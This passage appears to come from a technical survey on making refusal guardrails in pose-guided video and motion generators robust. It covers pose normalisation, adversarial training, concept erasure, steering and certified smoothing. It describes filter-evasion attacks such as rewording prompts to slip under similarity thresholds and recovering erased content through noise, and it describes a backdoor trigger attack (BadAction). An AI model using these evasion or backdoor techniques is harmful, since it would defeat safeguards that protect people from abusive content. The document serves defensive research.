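### When restricted and allowed inputs lie close together

Some conflicts remain however well the network learns. Let $R$ be the set of restricted inputs, $A$ the set of allowed inputs and $d$ a measure of distance. Suppose the developer wants the guardrail to refuse everything within a distance $r$ of every restricted input. It must then also refuse any allowed input within that distance. It can avoid false refusals only if

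$$d(a,c)>r\quad\text{for every } a\in A \text{ and } c\in R.$$

Suppose a policy depends on one number, the angle of an arm above the horizontal. It forbids 40 to 60 degrees and allows 0 to 30, and nobody uses the angles in between. With $r=5$, the guardrail refuses everything from 35 to 65 degrees, which affects no allowed gesture. With $r=15$, it starts refusing at 25 degrees and blocks a sixth of the allowed range. With $r=25$, it blocks half. A radius of 25 degrees is plausible because it is about the average elbow error of ordinary pose-estimation software.

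If allowed gestures must also stay allowed after a change of up to $r$, the gap has to be larger than $2r$. Otherwise a salute and a harmless gesture could both change into the same pose, and the guardrail would have to both refuse and allow it. In the example, this limits $r$ to less than 5 degrees. People hold their arms at every angle, so there is usually no gap, and any $r$ above zero causes some false refusals. Each new restricted pose adds another region to avoid, similar to the crowding of listed speakers for voices.

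The argument is sound, but it assumes a requirement that developers don't have to impose. A fair test requires refusal only when the changed input would still produce a restricted video. A perfect guardrail could pass this test even if the restricted and allowed poses were right next to each other.

This solution fails when the guardrail and the generator work from different measurements, for example when a filter extracts its own skeleton from the driving video. Suppose the angle the filter measures differs from the generator's by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. With a cutoff at 35 degrees, the filter misses 31% of salutes at 40 degrees and blocks 31% of harmless gestures at 30 degrees. Lowering the cutoff so that the filter misses only 5% of those salutes makes it block 74% of those harmless gestures. Training the filter on more examples can't fix this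 because its input lacks the information that separates the two, but giving it the generator's skeleton would.

### How a better measure changes the answer

Pixel distance is a poor guide to a pose's meaning, but joint angles can be a better one. Suppose that bending the elbow by 20 degrees turns a salute into a harmless gesture. If the forearm is 150 pixels long, that bend moves the wrist by 52 pixels.

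| Distance from the original salute | Largest movement of any joint | Largest change in any joint angle |
|---|---|---|
| Salute shifted across the frame | 100 pixels | 0 degrees |
| Harmless gesture | 52 pixels | 20 degrees |

Any radius measured in pixels that includes the shifted salute also includes the harmless gesture, whereas a radius of 10 degrees in joint angles includes the salute and excludes the gesture. However, joint angles don't distinguish a standing figure from the same figure lying on the floor. A perfect measure would be as hard to build as a perfect guardrail, but an imperfect one can still remove many conflicts.

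A guardrail can also learn its measure of similarity from data. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that filters for text prompts fail because they compare each prompt with one forbidden concept at a time and block it when the similarity crosses a threshold. An attacker can adjust the wording until the similarity falls just below that threshold. Their alternative adds a small network that moves the embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts further apart, then compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours in both groups.

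On four sets of prompts for sexual images, the system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the nudity that a detector found in the original model's pictures, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for an ordinary image filter. The system blurs parts of a picture only if the comparison flags the prompt, so the comparison must have flagged most of the prompts that led to nudity. But a comparison that flagged every prompt would do equally well on these sets, so this result alone isn't evidence of better separation.

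Widening the refused region without improving the measure can make a model's output much worse on allowed descriptions. De Matteis and colleagues adapted two erasure methods for image models to MoMask, a model that turns text into body movement. UCE redirects the listed violent descriptions to harmless movement. RECE starts from UCE, then repeatedly finds the nearest remaining neighbours and redirects those too. On allowed descriptions, the FID between generated and real movements (lower is better) was 0.06 for the unmodified model, 0.40 with UCE and 12.56 with RECE. The separation argument predicts this pattern, although a poor adaptation from images to movement could also explain part of the damage.

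### When the same pose has different meanings

A kneeling figure may be praying, or it may be mocking people who pray. The skeletons for the two cases can be identical, in which case the distance between them is zero by any measure. A guardrail that receives only the skeleton must then treat both cases alike. If it blocks such a skeleton with probability $q$, it blocks a share $q$ of the prayers and lets through a share $1-q$ of the mockery. The two error rates add up to 100%, and more skeletons in the training data can't change that. To distinguish the two cases, the guardrail needs another kind of input, as a filter did in the example of the hands beside a knife.

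Kicking a ball and kicking a person can take nearly the same movement, so *CSF*, the contextual safety filter for humanoid robots, also uses the command and the robot's surroundings. Its rules are written in ordinary language, and each names an unsafe behaviour and whom it would harm. A rule becomes active if the command resembles a description of unsafe behaviour or if the camera detects someone the rule protects.

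For each rule, the motion generator itself produces an unsafe example, $x_{\text{unsafe}}$, and a safe version of the requested movement, $x_{\text{safe}}$. While the generator is working, the filter takes its current estimate of the finished movement, $\hat{x}$, and calculates a safety margin:

$$m(\hat{x})=-\frac{(\hat{x}-x_{\text{safe}})\cdot(x_{\text{unsafe}}-x_{\text{safe}})}{\lVert x_{\text{unsafe}}-x_{\text{safe}}\rVert}$$

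The margin is zero at the safe example and becomes negative as the movement approaches the unsafe one. In the simplest version, the filter makes the smallest correction that brings the margins of all active rules back to zero. If no rule is active, it leaves the movement unchanged.

The test covered six rules on four motion generators, using 28 pairs of unsafe and harmless commands. Each command ran with three random seeds, in scenes with and without a protected person or animal, and with and without the filter, giving 2,688 clips. The right rule became active in every unsafe case and stayed inactive in the matching allowed scenes. With the filter, the rate of dangerous movements fell by about 90% for three generators and 80% for the fourth.

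The benchmark supplied the filter with information about who was in the scene, so the perfect activation rate doesn't include camera errors. Demonstrations with a real robot did use a camera, and the robot also stopped a punch partway when a person came into view. The reported preservation rate for harmless movements was 88% to 100%, but a movement counted as preserved if the filter moved it closer to the chosen safe alternative. A harmless kick that became a calm walk might therefore count as a success.

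The filter also responds to a person's presence, whether or not that person is the target. In one test, it blocked a command to kick high at a ball while a person was in view. That caution may be sensible for a heavy robot, but an animation tool with the same rule could refuse to generate a video of a parent playing football with a child.

The same experiment offers some evidence for the separation argument. The researchers measured how far the filter pushed harmless movements towards standing still, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (standing still). The score was 0.21 for Kimodo, whose representation keeps violent and safe movements well apart, and 0.64 for MotionHiFlow, whose compressed representation barely separates them. Because the separation was poor, the researchers also set the filter to pull MotionHiFlow's movements more strongly towards the safe example, so the comparison isn't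 clean.

For an animation model, the reference photo can provide part of the missing context. *BadAction* (2026) suggests that a network can learn to respond to a combination of inputs. The paper's attack makes an interactive video model produce a frozen video when the user enters a certain action. It worked 91.0% of the time when the action alone was the trigger and 82.1% when the trigger also required a pattern in the image. Refusal based on both photo and pose therefore seems feasible, although mockery is much harder to recognise than a fixed pattern.

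Some context isn't available at generation time. Someone can make a neutral video of a man kneeling and add an insulting caption a day later. Neither more training data nor a check on the finished video would catch that.

### Harmful movements made of harmless parts

The two parts of a kick, drawing the leg back and swinging it forward, are harmless and common in dance. A guardrail that checks frames one at a time also ignores their order, so it can't distinguish footage of a leg swinging forward from the same footage played backwards.

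De Matteis and colleagues show that a model can produce a punch from a description that mentions only the arm movements. Their benchmark draws on two captioned collections of movements, HumanML3D and Motion-X. They classify 7.7% of the movements in HumanML3D and 14.9% of those in Motion-X as toxic. Kicks are the largest toxic group in HumanML3D, making up 3.4% of all its movements.

They selected these movements by searching the captions for words such as "kick". This search works badly for the problem they describe, because it counts a punch as harmless if all its captions mention only an arm going back and forward. It presumably also counts a footballer's kick as toxic.

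Their own method, Latent Code Replacement, uses the fact that some motion models store movement as a sequence of codes from a fixed list. For each code $k$ it calculates

$$s_k=\frac{\text{number of toxic movements that contain } k}{\text{number of allowed movements that contain } k}$$

and replaces the codes with the highest scores by random safe ones. The method assumes that separate codes represent separate actions. If a kick used only codes that are equally common in dancing, none of them would have a high score and the kick would survive.

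The results on the two collections differ in a way that fits this concern. The table gives the FID between MoMask's output for toxic descriptions and real toxic movements. The aim is to match a model retrained without toxic movements, so a low FID is undesirable because it means the output resembles real toxic movements.

| Model | HumanML3D | Motion-X |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.96 | 2.03 |
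| Latent Code Replacement | 12.43 | 2.22 |
| Retrained without toxic movements | 13.64 | 8.44 |

On HumanML3D, the method comes close to the retrained model and barely affects allowed movements. On Motion-X, its output is almost as close to real toxic movements as the unmodified model's, which suggests that it removed little. The paper says that an excessively low FID suggests toxic movements persist, yet it presents the Motion-X results as a success. Removing only kicks from Motion-X raised the FID on toxic descriptions to 13.16, so removing many kinds of action at once may be the problem.

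Work on video generators has made more progress with movements that have names. *FOMO* (2026) suppressed six kinds of movement, including fighting and dancing, that the prompts described explicitly. It reduced the share of videos showing them from 96.67% to 12.50%. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in one open video model, the layers that connect the prompt to the picture carry information about specific movements, which makes them a good place to suppress a kick or a stabbing. A pose-guided model can receive a kick as a series of coordinates, without the word "kick", so a guardrail has to recognise the movement from the sequence itself.

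More data should help here, unlike with the kneeling figure, because the input includes the order and speed of the frames. The training examples would need to be whole sequences, including harmless ones with the same parts in a different order. Nobody could list every combination (100 short movements can form a million sequences of three), so success would again depend on how well the network generalises.

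### Where input-conditioned refusal works well

Despite these limits, an input filter saves time when it recognises a forbidden gesture, because the model doesn't have to generate the video. At PoseGuard's speed, generating a ten-second video at 24 frames per second takes 19 minutes. Refusal built into the model's weights doesn't save that time, but it still works if someone removes the filters.

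Input checks also don't have to cause many false refusals. *InGuard*, which checks the prompt first and the partly generated image later, reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% on five open image models. It disturbed harmless prompts 57.5% to 73.5% less than a separate external guardrail did, and added about a quarter as many parameters. These figures come from its developers, and the results are partly due to the later check.

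How much these limits matter depends on the policy, as PoseGuard's three categories show. If a rule protects a celebrity's signature pose, the pose itself is most of what the policy forbids, so a guardrail that recognises it reliably enforces most of the policy. Whether to refuse an offensive salute depends more on the setting, since the salute may appear in a historical drama. For kneeling, the decision depends almost entirely on the setting, so a skeleton is a poor basis for refusal, even though Wang and colleagues chose kneeling as one of their main examples.

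## Making refusal more stable, and what can be guaranteed

The simplest way to stop position, size and tilt from affecting refusal is to convert every skeleton to a standard form before the check, a step called *pose normalisation*. The guardrail can't react to these differences because the software has already removed them.

### Putting every skeleton in a standard form

Let $h$ be the midpoint between the hips, $\ell$ the distance from there to the midpoint between the shoulders, and $\varphi$ the angle by which that line leans away from vertical. The software replaces each keypoint $p_i$ with

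$$q_i=\frac{R(-\varphi)\,(p_i-h)}{\ell},$$

where $R(-\varphi)$ is the rotation that turns the spine upright. Moving the figure changes $p_i$ and $h$ by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. Enlarging it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Turning it adds an angle to $\varphi$, which the rotation then takes away. All three changes in PoseGuard's perturbation test would leave $q_i$ exactly as it was, however large they were, provided the keypoints stay in the frame.

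However, the rotation gives identical coordinates to a person standing with their arms at their sides and a person lying on the floor in the same position. A policy on images of corpses could depend on whether the person is standing or lying down. The developer can keep that information by skipping the rotation, or by giving the guardrail $\varphi$ as a separate number and training it to ignore small values.

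Normalisation also spreads errors in the hips and shoulders to every other joint. Suppose the torso is 200 pixels long and the software places the middle of the hips 20 pixels too far to one side. The estimated spine then leans by almost 6 degrees, and correcting for that lean moves a wrist that is 300 pixels from the hips by about 30 pixels. This could matter because the hips are among the joints that people place least consistently. If a picture stops at the waist, normalisation cannot use the hips as the centre.

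Normalisation does not correct for bent joints, longer limbs or missing keypoints. It also suits a removable filter better than refusal built into the weights, because the generator needs the original position and size to draw the person in the right place. No published work appears to measure how much normalisation helps a pose guardrail.

### Training on altered copies

Another option is to keep the original coordinates and train the guardrail on many versions of each restricted pose. In PoseGuard's loss, this would mean replacing each unsafe pose $p_i$ in the safety term with a randomly changed copy $T(p_i,d)$:

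$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t^{(i)},t,\tau(T(p_i,d))\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The target is still a black frame, so the developer needs no new footage. Allowed poses take more work, because the model has to learn the correct video for each changed skeleton. If the skeleton is shifted, the developer can shift the real frame by the same amount. If an elbow is bent, no real frame matches the new pose, but an unguarded copy of the model can supply the target, much as a frozen copy did in the training against voice cloning.

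Training on varied pictures adds nothing to the running time, and it made backdoor triggers much more reliable. But the gain may be limited to the kinds of changes in the training set. PoseGuard's random cropping, for example, includes no rotation. Engstrom and colleagues' digit classifier, trained to resist pixel changes, did worse on rotations and shifts than an ordinary one.

Training on varied examples sometimes also protects against kinds of change that the training didn't include. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erased people, such as the actor Margot Robbie, from an image model by training on each name in many contexts instead of one fixed prompt. In a test that tried to recover the erased person through noise instead of wording, the recovery score fell from 39.63% to 14.94%. This suggests that the varied prompts weakened the concept itself and not just its link to certain sentences. A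 pose guardrail might benefit in the same way from training on restricted gestures by performers with different builds, but testing this would require keeping at least one family of changes out of the training.

### Searching for the hardest copies

Random copies seldom include the ones most likely to get through. *Adversarial training* adds a search to each training step. The software looks for the change that weakens refusal the most, then trains on that version:

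$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{d\in D_i}\ S_\theta\big(T(p_i,d)\big)$$

Here $S_\theta$ is the safety loss for one pose. The set $D_i$ should contain only changes after which the unguarded model still produces a restricted video. Otherwise the search will soon turn the salute into a wave, because that is the easiest way to weaken refusal, and the model will learn to refuse waves. For shifts and rotations, the search could take the worst of ten random changes, since this method found more failures than a gradient search in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Trying ten candidates would add about ten runs of the network to each training step.

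*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) applied this idea to text prompts in its method, AdvUnlearn. The adversarial training noticeably damaged ordinary images, so the method adds a penalty for changing the output on a set of harmless prompts. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AdvUnlearn with several later methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often three attacks brought nudity back, in percent, and the FID of ordinary images (lower is better).

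| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 83.1 | 16.7 |
| ESD (no adversarial training) | 87.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 18.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 19.3 |
| Receler | 65.5 | 64.8 | 20.4 | 17.3 |
| STEREO | 45.8 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 18.3 |
| AEGIS | 12.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.4 |

A guardrail that resists one kind of attack can still fail against others. Receler resisted Ring-A-Bell fairly well but failed about two times in three against the other two attacks, although all three work through the prompt. It also resisted hostile wording in Weng and colleagues' benchmark, but often produced the content it was meant to block when generation started from recovered noise.

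AEGIS does best in this comparison, which its own developers ran. Li and colleagues argue that older methods train on one word, such as "nudity", and leave related words, such as "erotic", largely untouched. Their method searches for a training target near the centre of the whole group of related meanings. For poses, this would mean training against everything people recognise as a certain salute rather than against one recorded example.

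The results depend heavily on the setup. For AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk, *UnHype* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 3.40%, compared with 64.8% in the table. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, whereas the AdvUnlearn paper, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, recommends training the text encoder and reports that this is more robust. The prompts also differed. PoseGuard, too, trains the denoising network and leaves the pose encoder unchanged, so training the encoder may be worth trying. The AdvUnlearn paper presents it as an advantage that one robust text encoder can be plugged into different models, but a user could just as easily plug the original encoder back in.

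Published estimates of how much these defenses reduce image quality also differ. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO resists all existing attacks, including learned embeddings, which are much harder to defend against than hostile prompts. It also reports that STEREO has nearly twice the FID of ordinary erasure methods, but in the table above, STEREO's FID is almost the same as ESD's. A developer would have to measure both the protection and the loss of quality on their own model.

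### Checking further along the pipeline

Training makes the guardrail robust to more versions of an input. A check later in the pipeline can depend less on the input's form, because by then the generator has combined the photo, the prompt and the pose.

*InGuard*'s detector examines an early estimate of the finished picture. The newer image models in its tests learn a velocity $v$, the direction from noise to picture. If $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished picture), the estimate from the half-finished latent $x_t$ is

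$$\hat{x}=x_t+(1-t)\,v.$$

The model already calculates $v$ for its next step, so the estimate itself takes almost no extra computation. About halfway through generation, the detector's F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a detector for finished images.

The system as a whole was about as safe as separate prompt and image filters, but it blocked or altered only 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the filters. For both systems, these figures exclude requests that the benchmark rated as risky but that led to a safe picture without any guardrail. The prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of all requests with safe unguarded pictures, so the figures omit many of the cases most prone to false refusal.

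*InGuard* reports no test on perturbed inputs and leaves robustness to hostile rewriting for future work, so its results support a late check only indirectly. For a pose-guided model, a late detector could examine the half-finished video, where a shifted salute and a centred one look much alike. It would need training on such videos.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) check an earlier point, the text encoder's output, in *SafeGuider*. They found that the encoding of the end-of-prompt marker summarises the whole prompt and differs between ordinary and adversarial prompts. A classifier uses this encoding to detect unsafe prompts, and the system then searches for a safe version of the request. Attacks succeeded at most 5.48% of the time in the scenarios they tested, including types of attack not in the training data. But if the classifier relies partly on the unusual style of adversarial prompts,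 it may do less well on a plain paraphrase.

The method in *Pulling The REINS* steers generation instead of blocking it. The researchers found the steering direction $\delta$ from 500 labelled videos per model. During the first half of generation, the software adds this direction to the activations $h$ at one layer near the middle of the network:

$$\tilde{h}=h+\lambda\,\delta$$

The method then rescales the result to keep the colours from drifting. The researchers compared it with a prompt filter on one model, Wan2.1-1.3B, using ordinary and adversarial test prompts. The table gives the share of safe videos.

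| Guardrail | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Prompt filter | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| REINS | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The filter's safety rate fell only from 0.67 to 0.61 under attack, although the paper says it "collapses". The filter's improvement over no guardrail was slightly larger on the adversarial prompts (0.19) than on the ordinary ones (0.15). The rise in steering's safety rate from 0.72 to 0.79 shows that a direction learned from ordinary prompts also works on adversarial ones. It doesn't show that steering is stable under perturbation, because the two columns come from different collections of prompts, not from original and altered versions of the same ones.

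Steering raised the average share of safe videos across nine models from 0.51 to 0.74 on one benchmark and from 0.25 to 0.46 on another, which still left many unsafe videos. It reduced visual quality most in models that start from an image, as pose-guided models do. On the first benchmark, an automatic judge preferred the visual quality of these models' steered videos only 12% to 20% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

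Weng and colleagues' repair for erased models, IRECE, intervenes at one step fairly early in generation. It uses the model's attention to find the regions of the latent most closely linked to the erased object and replaces them with random noise. In the hardest test, which used noise recovered on the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the leak rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

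This is a large improvement, but leaks remain in a third to a half of the images. Results also varied by object. With ESD, the leak rate fell from 90.7% to 9.3% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 62.7% for automobiles. Acting too early disrupts the whole picture, while acting too late leaves traces of the object. A low attention threshold removes neighbouring things, and a high one misses parts of the target. Weng and colleagues show examples of the picture quality but don't measure it.

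A forbidden gesture would be easy to locate in a pose-guided model, since the skeleton gives the arm's position. But the skeleton would keep steering the remaining steps, so the model would probably draw the arm again. The repair would have to change the skeleton too. ESD shows a similar difficulty, because the repair lowered its leak rate by only about 12 points when the prompt named the object, but by 58 when the prompt was empty. UCE shows no such difference.

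### A majority vote over noisy copies

All the remedies so far rest on tests, which can miss the one change that gets through. *Randomised smoothing* can rule out failures within a stated distance of an input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the filter on every copy and takes the majority verdict. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the filter refuses skeleton $x$ and 0 when it allows it, the share of votes for refusal is

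$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The smoothed filter refuses if $g(x)$ is above one half.

Changing the skeleton slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. This limits how many votes can change. If the share for refusal is $p$ and the skeleton moves a total distance $r$, the share can fall no lower than

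$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. Setting the expression to one half gives the guaranteed radius:

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose the noise is 10 pixels and at least 95% of the noisy copies are refused. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)\approx1.645$, no change with a total distance below 16.4 pixels can alter the verdict. This holds for any filter and any method of searching for the change.

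The total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The guarantee covers moving one wrist by up to 16.4 pixels if everything else stays still. If all 18 keypoints of a skeleton move together by $t$ pixels, the total distance is $t\sqrt{18}$, so the guarantee covers a shift of only up to 3.9 pixels.

| Noise | Share of votes for refusal | One keypoint moves | All 18 move together |
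|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 95% | 16.4 pixels | 3.9 pixels |
| 10 pixels | 99.9% | 30.9 pixels | 7.3 pixels |
| 30 pixels | 95% | 49.3 pixels | 11.6 pixels |
| 30 pixels | 99.9% | 92.7 pixels | 21.9 pixels |

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the poses harder to tell apart. For a forearm of 150 pixels, noise of 10 pixels at the elbow and wrist changes the arm's angle by about 5 degrees, and noise of 30 pixels changes it by about 16. If a salute and a wave differ by 15 degrees, the filter can't reliably separate them with 30 pixels of noise, and the vote moves towards an even split. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a partial remedy for images, in which a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. A model that repairs noisy skeletons could do the same for poses.

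Nobody can calculate the true share of votes for refusal, so the system estimates a lower limit from a finite sample of noisy copies. If all 59 copies in a sample lead to refusal, the true share is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Even 10,000 unanimous votes raise the lower limit only to about 99.95% at 99% confidence, which limits the guaranteed radius to 3.3 times the standard deviation of the noise.

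### Choosing noise to match the change

The guaranteed shift is small because the system adds separate noise to every coordinate. Using the same kind of noise as the expected change guarantees the verdict for much larger shifts. If the system instead moves each copy of the whole skeleton by one random offset, with a standard deviation of 100 pixels in each direction, a 95% vote guarantees the verdict for any shift of up to 164 pixels. A good filter can tolerate far more of this noise because it varies only two numbers and leaves the gesture intact.

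Rotation works the same way, because a turn of 5 degrees followed by a turn of 3 about the same point is a turn of 8. Random turns with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a 95% vote cover rotations of up to 16.4 degrees. Unlike normalisation, this allows for a tilted camera while preserving the difference between standing and lying figures. Scale factors multiply instead of adding, so the noise must be added to their logarithms. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same vote, the guarantee covers figures from 15% smaller to 18% larger.

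Skeletons are convenient here because these operations are exact on coordinates. Rotating an image means interpolating new pixel values from the old ones, so two rotations give a slightly different image from a single larger one, and a certificate has to allow for the difference. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called COMMIT that certifies systems with several sensors against geometric changes. No published certificate of this type appears to cover a pose guardrail.

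The two approaches also work well together. If the system adds separate noise to each keypoint and then centres every noisy copy on its hips, moving the original skeleton has no effect on the votes. The guarantee then covers a shift of any length, plus a further change of up to 16.4 pixels in total. Turning each copy upright would extend the guarantee to rotations of any size, but the system would again confuse standing with lying.

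### Certificates for existing guardrails

Recent work has produced certificates for text filters and for filters that judge an image together with a text. Text needs a different kind of noise because nothing in it corresponds directly to normally distributed noise. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) randomly replaces or masks words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text from images, but describes the right noise for prompts as an open problem.

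Delattre and colleagues certify LLaVAGuard against simultaneous changes to an image and its text. They show that separate certificates for the two inputs don't amount to a joint one, because changing both can reverse the verdict even if each change stays within its own limit. The same problem would arise for a reference photo and a skeleton. Their method handles one continuous and one discrete input, so it might also suit a skeleton in which some keypoints move and others disappear.

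They tested it on memes in which the picture and the text are each harmless but the combination is not. They selected the 100 of 400 such cases for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. The average guarantee covered an image change of 3.76 together with one added token (a word or part of a word). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 3.76 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture shifts each value by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

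Even this depends on a very cautious rule. Instead of a majority, the system needs only 0.0046% of the noisy copies, or about 1 in 22,000, to look unsafe. For a threshold $\tau$, the radius becomes

$$r=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

and this threshold adds 3.9 times the noise to every radius. The average radius for changes to the image alone was 3.99. If the noise level was 1.0, the higher of the two in the study, almost all of that radius came from the threshold, and a majority vote would have guaranteed very little. The price is false refusals, since a harmless meme needs only a few unlucky noisy copies to count as unsafe.

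The guarantees shrink quickly as more of the text changes. For an image change of 0.5, the system could certify 36% to 38% of cases with three added tokens and almost none with five or more. When the attacker could replace words anywhere in the text, the average guarantee covered only a third of a token. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. In that case the verdict should change, so a larger guarantee would be wrong.

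Each certificate also took 10,000 runs of the filter. On a fast graphics card, these took about 156 seconds for the image alone and 500 seconds for the full range of joint changes. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees. A filter that reads only keypoints could be a tiny network, so 10,000 runs on a skeleton would take little compute.

Refusal inside a generator is much harder to certify. Each vote requires generating a whole video and having a judge label it. At PoseGuard's speed, generating 10,000 clips of 24 frames would take 13 days on one graphics card, and even 59 would take almost two hours. The guarantee would apply only to the majority verdict, not to any single run, so an operator would have to collect new votes for every request.

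*Cert-LAS* (2026), which concerns hidden ownership marks in image generators, argues that certificates for small classifiers can't be transferred directly to diffusion models. It belongs to a line of work that adds noise to a model's weights instead of its input, to guarantee that a mark survives small changes to the model. A similar certificate for refusal would be valuable for open models, where fine-tuning is a bigger threat than a shifted skeleton.

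There are also theorems about the erased model itself. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), an erased concept can't return in combination with others if the model's output carries no information about it and the concepts are cleanly separable. The leaks from recovered noise suggest that existing methods don't meet the first condition, and kicks made of ordinary dance movements don't meet the second. The paper also concludes that erasure inevitably reduces image quality to some extent.

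### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers the guardrail's decision on an input, not the meaning of the resulting video. Suppose random bends at the elbow have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and 95% of the votes are for refusal. The guarantee then covers bends of up to 16.4 degrees. If the salute becomes a harmless wave at 15 degrees, the certificate proves that the guardrail will wrongly refuse waves between 15 and 16.4 degrees. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in a certified digit classifier, and the separation argument explains why a larger radius makes it worse.

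A wrong decision can be as stable as a right one. If the filter has not learned to recognize a certain salute, 99% of the noisy copies may lead to a video, and the certificate then guarantees that every nearby version will also get through. The guarantee also does not cover a salute in the reference photo, or changes that retargeting software makes to a skeleton after the filter has approved it.

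The size of the certified region is therefore useful only alongside human labels for videos generated without the guardrail at several distances inside that region. If people already judge a tenth of the videos harmless at half the certified radius, the developer should reduce the noise or measure distance differently before trying to certify a larger region.
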